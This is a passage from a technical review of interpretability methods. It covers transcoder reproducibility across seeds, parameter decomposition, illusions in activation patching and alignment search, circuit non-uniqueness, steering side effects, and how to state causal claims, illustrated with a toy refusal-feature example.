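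Better training could reduce these errors, but a transcoder that perfectly fit a feedforward layer of ReLU neurons would return those same neurons, which it was meant to replace. The layer's output is a linear function of its input except at the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off, and there it bends. A transcoder that computes the same function on every input must bend at the same boundaries. Each latent has only one boundary, so the transcoder needs a latent for every neuron, provided that no two neurons share a boundary. It can therefore return different units only if its output differs from the layer's on some inputs. Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so for them the argument holds only roughly.

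### Which latents return with another seed?

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many transcoder latents resemble neurons. They called a latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. These latents were a minority of each dictionary, but in the later layers they typically accounted for about half of all activations.

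To test reproducibility, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if some latent in the other transcoder had an encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 with it.

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Shared and aligned with a neuron | Activations due to shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
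| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The smallest transcoders shared about 30% of their latents, and those with a million latents shared only about 2%. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs shared 30% and 42%. The models and matching rules differ, but these results give no sign that predicting a layer's output makes the dictionary more reproducible.

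Most of the latents shared across runs were neuron features, except in the largest transcoders. This makes sense, because the neurons are fixed, so every run can find them. Neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's derivatives. In a published transcoder for the same layer, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3, whether measured with all the latents or only the neuron features. With only the other latents, it was about 0.05.

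Part of the disagreement between seeds seems to come from training. In TopK transcoders, the latents that did not match a neuron had a median encoder similarity of 0.48 with their own random starting directions, while two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity near zero. Many latents therefore stayed close to their starting directions, which depend on the seed. In a transcoder with a different activation function, most of the latents in use moved much further.

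Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting each encoder direction near a neuron's direction. The transcoder reached the same loss as one with a random start, but faster. However, 92% of its latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The loss evidently can't be used to choose between these two very different dictionaries.

These results do not show that neurons are the correct features. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, and transcoder latents that combine two to four neurons represent "red" more cleanly. Transcoders are also much better than neurons at detecting particular pairs of words. For 75.6% of the pairs tested, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the pair, while the text that most strongly activated the neurons almost never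 did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself represents such features. They also compared single latents, so their figures do not show how often two seeds would give the same attribution graph.

### Splitting the weights

A transcoder introduces new weights, which may compute something that the original layer does not. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the network's own weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed the first version, which needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a version that needed less compute, was more robust, and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced its successor, VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model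 Parameters*.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T} + \Delta.$$

Each part reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the parts can represent features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

Many sets of parts have the same sum, so VPD also favours sets in which only a few parts matter for each input. The coloured shapes show why this criterion needs care. Let $b$, $r$, $s$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for blue, red, square and circle. One later unit has weights $b - r$, so it receives 1 for blue and $-1$ for red. Another has weights $s - c$, so it receives 1 for square and $-1$ for circle.

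We can split these weights into one part for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square needs two parts. We can also split them into one part for each kind of object. The blue-square part reads $b + s$ and adds half the result to each unit. The blue-circle part reads $b + c$, adds half the result to the colour unit and subtracts half from the shape unit. If we define the other two parts in the same way, the four parts again add up exactly to the weights. For a blue square, the blue-square part reads 2 and sends the correct value of 1 to each unit. We could therefore delete the other three parts together and still get the right output, using one part instead of two.

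VPD therefore uses a stricter test, in which we may delete the unimportant parts in any combination. The composed parts fail it.

| Parts kept for a blue square | Colour unit | Shape unit |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue square, red square | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

Choosing other reading directions would not help. The activation for a blue square equals the activation for a red square plus the one for a blue circle minus the one for a red circle, so any direction that gives zero for those three also gives zero for a blue square. The separate parts pass the test, because the parts for red and circle give zero on a blue square and we can keep or delete them freely.

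The other network with these activations has a unit for each kind of object. Its blue-square unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b \cdot x + s \cdot x - 1)$, and the other units have the same form. When the input is a blue square, the blue-circle unit receives $1 - 1 = 0$, so it outputs 0 whether or not we delete its weights. The composed parts therefore pass the strict test, and the network needs only one of them for each object. Parameter decomposition can thus give different results for the two networks.

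The strict test also rules out memorisation. Without it, a decomposition could use a separate part for every training example, add a final part to correct the sum, and reproduce every output perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that we would learn nothing about the network from such parts. They fail the strict test because keeping the parts that belong to other examples would disturb the output.

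### Results on a language model

Nobody can test every combination of deletions in a real network. VPD trains a second network to predict an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each part and token, and training may then scale the part by any factor between $g$ and 1. Some of these factors are random, and others come from an adversarial search for factors that damage the output as much as possible.

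Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, covering the attention and feedforward layers, and allowed 38,912 parts. About 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token.

The parts do not have to follow the network's architecture. For example, two parts in one attention layer help several heads attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes the bracket in "< u, v >". Deleting one feedforward part reduced the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, deleting another reduced it to 0.243, and deleting both reduced it to 0.046.

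How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what else we delete. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. With all the parts but no remainders, it was 2.72. Random deletions raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the important parts raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. Deletions chosen to do the most damage had a much larger effect. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 25.3 after 160 steps. The decomposition therefore only partly passes the strict test, because deleting some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts still changes the output greatly.

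The method did better on feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count used a different threshold from the earlier one.) Transcoders for the same model used nearly all their latents, however many they had. The stable count is encouraging, but decompositions with the same number of parts can still contain different parts.

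### Does simplicity still decide?

Even when a set of parts passes the strict test exactly, another set may pass it too. In the earlier toy example, a network counts the adults and children in a picture and adds the two counts with weights $(1, 1)$. We can treat these weights as one part or split them into $(1, 0)$ for adults and $(0, 1)$ for children. Both versions sum to the original weights and pass the test. If a picture shows only adults, the children's part has an input of zero, so we can delete it.

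VPD uses two penalties to choose. One counts the important parts on each input. The other also depends on how often each part matters, so that training separates mechanisms that different inputs use. If every importance is 0 or 1 and part $c$ matters on $n_c$ inputs in a batch, the penalties are proportional to

$$\sum_c n_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c).$$

Suppose a batch has 100 pictures, 45 with adults only, 45 with children only and 10 with both. The single part matters on all 100, and each of the separate parts matters on 55.

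| Description | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One part for the sum | 100 | 666 |
| Separate parts for adults and children | 110 | 639 |

The first penalty is lower for the single part and the second is lower for the separate ones, so the answer depends on how strongly the researcher weights each penalty. With 1,000 pictures in the same proportions, the second penalty is also lower for the single part (9,967 against 10,017), so as the formula stands, even the batch size can affect the answer. The mix of pictures matters too. If 20 of the 100 pictures showed both adults and children, 40 showed only adults and 40 showed only children, both penalties would be lower for the single part, although the network's weights would be the same.

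Bushnaq and colleagues mention a larger case of this kind, a known toy construction in which 64 small circuits share a narrow layer in groups of eight and only one circuit is active at a time. Adding up the weights of a whole group still gives a matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction, so the first penalty alone would not push VPD to separate the circuits within a group. The researchers added the second penalty partly for this reason, after noticing that some parts in their decompositions seemed to serve two unrelated functions.

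They acknowledge that this choice is provisional. They want the shortest description of the network's computation, but they minimise something closer to the length of a description of the weights in use, and they say the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a part is. Some parts also belong together in larger mechanisms, and the procedure that groups them has its own setting, which trades the number of mechanisms against their complexity.

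Researchers also have to choose how robust a decomposition must be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough robustness for the deletions and inputs that a researcher is likely to care about, so the answer depends on the purpose of the study. They don't require a decomposition to withstand every possible deletion, because a determined search can exploit tiny interference from parts that almost never matter, and the stricter requirement could therefore exclude short descriptions that most researchers would accept.

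## Do ablation and patching single out one explanation?

Researchers usually test a proposed feature by intervening on it. In an ablation, they set it to zero or to a neutral value. In activation patching, they replace an activation, or its component along one direction, with the value from another input. If the output changes as the explanation predicts, the explanation passes the test.

Ablation and patching seem decisive partly because interventions solve the identifiability problem in causal representation learning, the study of how to recover hidden causes from data.

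### Interventions on the hidden variables

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023) proved one such theorem in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*. They assume that hidden variables $z$ influence one another linearly, without loops, and that the data are a linear mixture $x = Gz$. They also assume that $z$ could be computed from $x$ if $G$ were known. The investigator has samples from the undisturbed system and from several experiments, each of which changes one hidden variable. The investigator doesn't need to know which variable each experiment changes.

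If every intervention is perfect, meaning it cuts the variable off from its causes, one experiment per hidden variable is enough to determine $G$ and the hidden model, up to order and scale. If one variable has no experiment, different models fit the data equally well. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) extended this to nonlinear generators in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, using two different perfect interventions on each variable.

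We can see why experiments help by returning to the grey squares, with independent size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, both of variance 1. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the directions that read the two factors from the data, so that $z_i = r_i \cdot x$. If $x$ has two coordinates, its inverse covariance matrix is

$$\Theta = r_1 r_1^{\mathsf T} + r_2 r_2^{\mathsf T}.$$

Now suppose an experiment raises the variance of size to 4. The first term shrinks to a quarter, and the matrix changes by

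$$\Theta' - \Theta = -\tfrac34\, r_1 r_1^{\mathsf T}.$$

Only $r_1$ appears in this difference, so the investigator learns how to read size from the data, up to sign and scale. An experiment on brightness gives $r_2$ in the same way.

The theorems require each experiment to act on one true hidden variable. An interpretability researcher instead changes the network's activations along a direction from the dictionary being tested. If the dictionary is wrong, this changes a mixture of the network's variables, so the theorems do not apply.

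### A perfect patch along the wrong direction

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how badly this can go. A network much like their toy example takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden units and an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output is always $x$ and comes from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, since it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never does, because it is always zero.

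Suppose a researcher believes that the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ carries $x$. To test this, they run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the component along this direction from a run on $x = 3$. The patch adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the units. The table compares this patch with two others between the same inputs.

| What the researcher patches | Resulting units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 1 |
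| The direction $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(2,\ 1,\ 1)$ | 3 |
| The first two units completely | $(3,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 1 |
| The third unit | $(1,\ 0,\ 3)$ | 3 |

The patch along $(1, 1, 0)$ gives exactly the output for $x = 3$, and it works equally well for any other pair of inputs. But the direction lies entirely within the first two units, and replacing both units completely has no effect.

A change of coordinates, like the one to sums and differences in the earlier toy layer, explains this. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_1 - h_2$. The output is then

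$$y = p - q + h_3.$$

On every normal input, $p$ and $q$ both equal $x$ and cancel. The patch changes $p$ but leaves $q$ at its old value, so they no longer cancel. Raising $p$ alone does raise the output, but the network does not normally get $x$ from $p$.

Researchers are likely to run into such directions because some methods search for the patch that works best. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that if a direction mixes a disconnected direction and a dormant one at an angle $\alpha$, the patch changes the dormant part in proportion to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$. The change is largest at 45 degrees, so the search favors mixing the two equally.

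### The illusion in GPT-2

The same thing happens in a real language model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small can fill in "Mary". Earlier work found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name, John, came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to attend to the other name.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position in the hidden neurons of layer 8's feedforward layer, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of the first direction that the feedforward layer's output weights map to zero, and the part of the second that is mapped to zero by the weights the later heads use to read the residual stream.

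Each score below is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that a patch removes on average. A score of 100% means no preference is left, and a higher score means the model now prefers the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
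| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the position. In the feedforward layer, the effect mostly disappears when the ignored part is removed, and patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The toy network shows the same pattern. The researchers could also find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch does not require the layer to have learned anything.

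They found a stronger version of the illusion in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, they looked for a direction they could patch to make the model replace one fact's answer with the other's, such as saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such patches often worked in layers where patching all the hidden neurons had a negligible effect. At the patched token, each patch is equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights. This may explain an earlier finding that such edits can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it.

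### A reply and some safeguards

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, who work on DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would find acceptable, and that the cases in GPT-2 came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they also pointed out that an explanation found by DAS can still be good for prediction and control.

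The toy network partly supports them. Someone can control the output perfectly through $(1, 1, 0)$, but predictions based on this direction are less reliable. If we run the network on $x = 3$ and set the third unit to 1, the units are $(3, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1, even though the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ is unchanged. A researcher who thought the output depended on this direction alone would have predicted 3. So the explanation works for the patches used to find it but fails when something else changes.

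The comparisons Makelov and colleagues make can also serve as checks on patching, which they do not reject. A researcher can remove the ignored part of a direction and patch again, or compare the original result with that of patching the whole component. In the toy network, removing the ignored part leaves $(0, 1, 0)$. All inputs have the same value along this direction, so patching it does nothing. They also recommend identifying which components write to the direction and which read from it, as they did for the direction in the residual stream.

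They also advise working at a bottleneck such as the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch. This makes the illusion less likely but does not rule it out. The toy network's three hidden units are also a bottleneck, and the illusion still occurs there.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

These safeguards catch one kind of wrong explanation. How many explanations pass a causal test perfectly is a separate question, and for a very small network one can count them. The experimenters behind *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has many equivalent formulas, including

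$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b), \qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a).$$

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found four kinds of non-uniqueness.

- **Several circuits.** A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections. After removing everything else, 85 different circuits still computed XOR without error.
- **Several interpretations of one circuit.** On average, there were 535.8 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that were consistent with their activations.
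- **Several algorithms.** The experimenters tested two candidate algorithms with patches between inputs. For both, they found intermediate steps in the network that responded to every patch as the algorithm predicted.
- **Several locations.** One algorithm could match different groups of neurons. There were 159 such matches for the two algorithms together.

One neuron can have two interpretations because the researcher has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.3 the neuron computes "or", and with a cutoff of 0.7 it computes "and".

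No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Over the same range, the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700.

The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. The search kept every circuit that worked, not just the smallest ones, so a working circuit with an idle neuron added could count as another circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. When a network had to learn several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions.

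The problem persisted with more realistic data. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one in these experiments.

### Almost any algorithm can fit

To test by patching whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. DAS allows only linear maps, so each variable is a direction or a set of directions, but the definition of a successful test does not require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, one can align any network with any algorithm for the same task under fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different hidden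 activations.

A network with a single hidden number shows how this is possible. Let $h = 2a + b$, and let the output be 1 if $h$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, and 0 otherwise, so that the network computes XOR. Someone claims that the network first computes $v = (a \text{ and } b)$ and then outputs $(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } v$. Their map translates $h$ into the value of $v$ and a record of the input.

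The four normal inputs have hidden values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A patch that changes only $v$ produces a combination that no normal input produces, such as $v = 1$ with the input $a = 0$, $b = 1$, so the map can translate it back to any hidden value other than those four.

| Patched value of $v$ | Recorded input $(a, b)$ | Output the algorithm predicts | Hidden value the map assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 3.2 |
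| 1 | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1.5 |

The network gives the predicted output for each of these values, so the explanation passes every patch of $v$. The other formula for XOR, with $v = (a \text{ and not } b)$, can be made to pass in the same way, so passing the test shows only that the map was flexible enough.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, the models' outputs after patching matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, although these models could not do the task. Linear maps are much less able to produce such a spurious match. But requiring linear maps assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, and it might not. The dilemma in the paper's title is that the test is uninformative unless the maps are restricted, and the test itself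 does not supply a restriction.

### Are different circuits different mechanisms?

Non-uniqueness matters less if the competing explanations are variants of the same account. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, the models saw a sequence such as A B C D, some distracting words, and then A B C again, and had to predict D.

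The experimenters drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition and model, 75 in total, with a procedure that removes a connection if patching it barely changes the output. The circuits looked specialised, since in the largest model two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections.

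However, two circuits extracted from the same band had only 38.5% in common, so most of the variation came from the extraction. Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three conditions alone recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. In these models, swapping activations between bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

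To test whether these methods could distinguish mechanisms that really differ, the experimenters trained small transformers on a task in which an initial cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. They checked by ablation that copying needed the attention heads and the table needed the feedforward layers. In the six models that passed this check, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under the same condition. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

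The control makes the main result more convincing. It also suggests that counting circuits overstates the number of mechanisms, because two circuits in different places may be samples from one larger set of connections. That possibility is less reassuring for the XOR networks, where the rival explanations included different algorithms as well as different locations.

The title is also slightly stronger than the experiments support. A model may contain several redundant routes that can each perform the task, and circuits that work equally well could follow different ones. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but don't demonstrate it. They also studied connections between whole attention heads and feedforward layers, and leave open whether circuits made of SAE or transcoder latents behave the same way.

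Their results also depend on a strict test that keeps only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit. Under this looser rule, the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions was 0.22 to 0.85 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly complete.

### Features that look separate

An intervention can also have many effects besides the intended one. Mueller and colleagues measured this with artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and checked how the latents related to these four concepts.

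The latents looked well separated by the usual correlational measures. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. The experimenters then steered the models with one latent for each value of a concept, such as "past tense". They chose the latent with the highest estimated effect on that value, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts had changed.

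A latent's selectivity here is the size of its effect on its own target divided by the total size of its effects on the other concepts. For ordinary SAEs trained on data with little correlation between concepts, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.30. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine values of other concepts, so a typical side effect would be about half as large as the intended effect. The best latent in each SAE scored between 0.74 and 1.21.

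Steering with two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This can happen even if neither latent is selective. Suppose that pushing one latent by $s$ and another by $t$ changes the scores for two concepts by

$$\Delta_{\text{sentiment}} = s + 0.5\,t, \qquad \Delta_{\text{tense}} = 0.5\,s + t.$$

The effects add perfectly, but each latent still changes both concepts. Mueller and colleagues interpret additivity as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces. I think this evidence is weak, because any roughly linear effect is additive, even when two latents have the same direction. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this interpretation, since they argue that separate subspaces would not make features selective.

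The experiment is also limited because its sentences came from a simple grammar and its probes measure traces of a concept in the last layer, not the text the model would generate. Pushing a latent to five times its maximum also takes the model far from its normal activations. Even so, a study that steered one latent and checked only its target concept would have missed all the side effects.

### A guarantee and its price

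The theorems at the start of this section suggest another approach, intervening on the concepts in the text. Changing a sentence from positive to negative changes its sentiment, whatever directions the network uses to represent it. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in the autoencoders described earlier.

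They assume that an activation is a linear function of the concepts behind the text, $h = Ac$. For a pair of texts, the difference between the activations is then

$$h' - h = A(c' - c),$$

and every concept that stays the same drops out. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from codes that are as sparse as the changes in the concepts.

To see why sparsity helps, suppose that only sentiment and formality vary, each by continuous amounts. A third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in formality, and a third in both. The average number of coordinates that change per pair is $(1 + 1 + 2)/3 \approx 1.33$. If we rotate the two directions by 45 degrees, a change in one concept changes both coordinates, and the average rises to 2. A limit of 1.33 therefore rules out the rotation. If both concepts changed in every pair, the average would be 2 with or without the rotation,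 so a limit of 2 would not rule it out.

When the method recovers the concepts that vary, adding a learned direction to a text's activation gives the activation of a text that differs in only one concept. The theorem that guarantees this requires several conditions besides linearity.

- For every varying concept, there must be pairs in which it stays the same, and between them these pairs must change all the others. No pair has to differ in a single concept.
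- The changes must be continuous in size. It is not obvious that a concept such as language, which is either English or French, satisfies this.
- The directions of the varying concepts must be linearly independent. There can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions, which excludes superposition among these concepts.
- The researcher must give the autoencoder as many latents as there are varying concepts, and must know how many concepts change in an average pair.

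In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the method did best where two concepts were correlated. The average correlation between each concept and its matching latent was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a large public SAE and 0.77 for a supervised probe. Its advantage over the SAE was small on some realistic datasets, such as one about refusals (0.62 against 0.61), where the probe reached 0.90. The number of concepts in real text is unknown, so Joshi and colleagues used as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which the theorem does not cover. The extra latents lowered these correlations substantially, although steering became more accurate.

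Mueller and colleagues included this autoencoder in their steering tests. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated, its average selectivity was 0.33 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma, only slightly better than ordinary SAEs. Steering would have been selective if the theorem's conditions had held, so at least one condition probably failed, or training missed the best solution.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the recovery of concepts that vary between texts (data-generating factors, in the sense used here) as the activations encode them. It does not establish that later layers use each concept as a separate variable. In the main tests, the activations came from the end of the network's last layer, so there were no later layers to use the concepts.

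## What can be claimed if several decompositions pass every test?

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE latent that is active when a language model declines harmful requests. She labels it "refusal" and sets it to zero, and the model stops refusing on her test prompts. A colleague trains another SAE, in which three latents share this effect instead of one.

A toy layer shows how two decompositions can both predict every experiment correctly. Three perpendicular directions carry the numbers $h = (h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and the model refuses if their sum is above 1. A request about weapons gives $(3, 0, 0)$, one about fraud gives $(0, 3, 0)$, and one about malware gives $(0, 0, 3)$.

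Her dictionary, A, has a refusal latent along $(1, 1, 1)$ and three latents for the kind of request, the first along $(2, -1, -1)$. It builds the weapons activation from two parts:

$$(3, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1) + (2, -1, -1).$$

His dictionary, B, has one latent along each axis. The table shows what happens to a weapons request.

| Intervention | Resulting $h$ | Sum | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
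| None | $(3,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 3 | Yes |
| Remove A's refusal latent | $(2,\ -1,\ -1)$ | 0 | No |
| Remove A's weapons latent | $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ | 3 | Yes |
| Remove B's first latent | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0 | No |
| Remove B's second latent | $(3,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 3 | Yes |

On a fraud request, removing A's refusal latent stops the refusal again, but removing B's first latent does nothing. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, and both researchers can predict every row, but they disagree about whether the model has one refusal feature or three.

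### Stating the quantity and the leftover class

Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on causality and interpretability, would ask both researchers to rewrite their claims to name the quantity being claimed (the estimand), the interventions used, and the equivalence class of decompositions that the evidence can't distinguish. Her estimand is the average change in the refusal rate, over some population of prompts, when A's latent is set to zero. She estimates this from her test prompts. The intervention sets a latent to zero at one layer, and the equivalence class contains at least A and B.

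The evidence can determine the change in the refusal rate, because it is the same for every explanation in the class. The number of refusal features is one under A and three under B, so the evidence cannot determine it.

To match claims with evidence, Joshi and colleagues use three levels of causal question from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Level | Question about the latent | What a positive answer supports |
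|---|---|---|
| Association | Does its activity predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does setting it to zero change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on prompts like those tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this jailbreak. Would it have refused if the latent had been active? | For this prompt and this change, it would have |

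Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues doubt that ordinary activation patching ever provides evidence at the third level, the counterfactual one, because a counterfactual requires a model of everything that stays fixed.

This seems too strict for questions about a specific edit to the activations. A network's output depends only on its input and on the random numbers used to pick each word, so a researcher can hold both fixed and rerun the prompt with the edit. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat a network together with its inputs as a complete causal model, which supports this reading.

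The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a weapons request, so that the layer's activation is $(0.3, 0, 0)$ and the model complies, and we ask whether it would have refused if it had recognised the harm. With dictionary A, we would add the refusal part and get $(1.3, 1, 1)$. With dictionary B, we would raise the first latent and get $(3, 0, 0)$. The model refuses in both cases, but a later unit that reads the malware axis receives 1 with A and 0 with B, so the wording of the refusal could differ.

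Joshi and colleagues also hold that what can be identified depends on the interactions available. They compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, in the refusal example, if the model refuses every test prompt about weapons, B's first latent could represent either weapons or the refusal of weapons requests. Harmless questions about the history of weapons would help to separate the two. A latent's label therefore depends partly on which texts the researcher compared.

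In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded so that they could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. A typical case is "the model encodes X" when the evidence is that a probe can predict X. The share falls to 47% when cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording, not the reliability of the findings.

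The main advantage of this approach is that a carefully stated claim still holds when another laboratory trains a different dictionary. Its weakness is that nobody can write out the equivalence class for a real network. Finding two dictionaries shows that the class has at least two members, but not how many more there are or how different they might be. As an approximation, Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report how an explanation varies with seeds, datasets and methods, and to present all the explanations that pass the tests instead of picking one arbitrarily.

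Méloux and colleagues also show that asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation unique. An explanation that is correct on ten questions is also correct on any five of them, so dropping questions cannot shrink the set of exact explanations. Asking more questions often shrinks the set, but it would not separate A from B, because both predict the effect of every possible change to $h$. To separate them, we would have to restrict which explanations are allowed, and Méloux and colleagues would want that restriction reported as an assumption, not a finding.

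### Claims that hold under both dictionaries

A's four latents and B's three latents span the same three-dimensional subspace. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it. Removing the subspace changes an activation from $h$ to $h - UU^{\mathsf T}h$. If we choose other perpendicular directions in the same subspace, $U$ becomes $UQ$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, and

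$$UQ(UQ)^{\mathsf T} = UQQ^{\mathsf T}U^{\mathsf T} = UU^{\mathsf T}.$$

The intervention is therefore the same whichever directions we use, and so is its effect. Some other statements hold under only one dictionary.

| Statement | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared subspace stops refusals on the test prompts | True | True |
| Removing the component along $(1, 1, 1)$ stops them too | True | True |
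| Removing one latent stops all of these refusals | True | False |
| Removing one latent stops refusals about weapons but not about fraud | False | True |

The researcher with dictionary A can still report that zeroing her latent stops refusals. Zeroing it subtracts a particular vector, so her colleague can confirm the result without having A. She should not add that this latent is the model's only refusal variable. Her colleague can report the effects of his three latents, but should not conclude that the model has three separate refusal mechanisms.

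The later weights give us more information, since in this example they use only the sum. But as with the counts of adults and children and their total, a full account may also need the three separate quantities if earlier layers compute them.

A claim about a subspace can also be too weak to be interesting. Removing the entire activation would stop refusals too, so the subspace should be small, and removing it should have a larger effect than removing others of the same size. Méloux and colleagues describe a test of this general kind that takes little compute. If the tested subspace has a larger effect than all of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most $1/21$, or about 5%. But random subspaces are an easy comparison because they usually contain little of the activation. A fairer control would use subspaces in which activations vary about as much as in the tested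 one.

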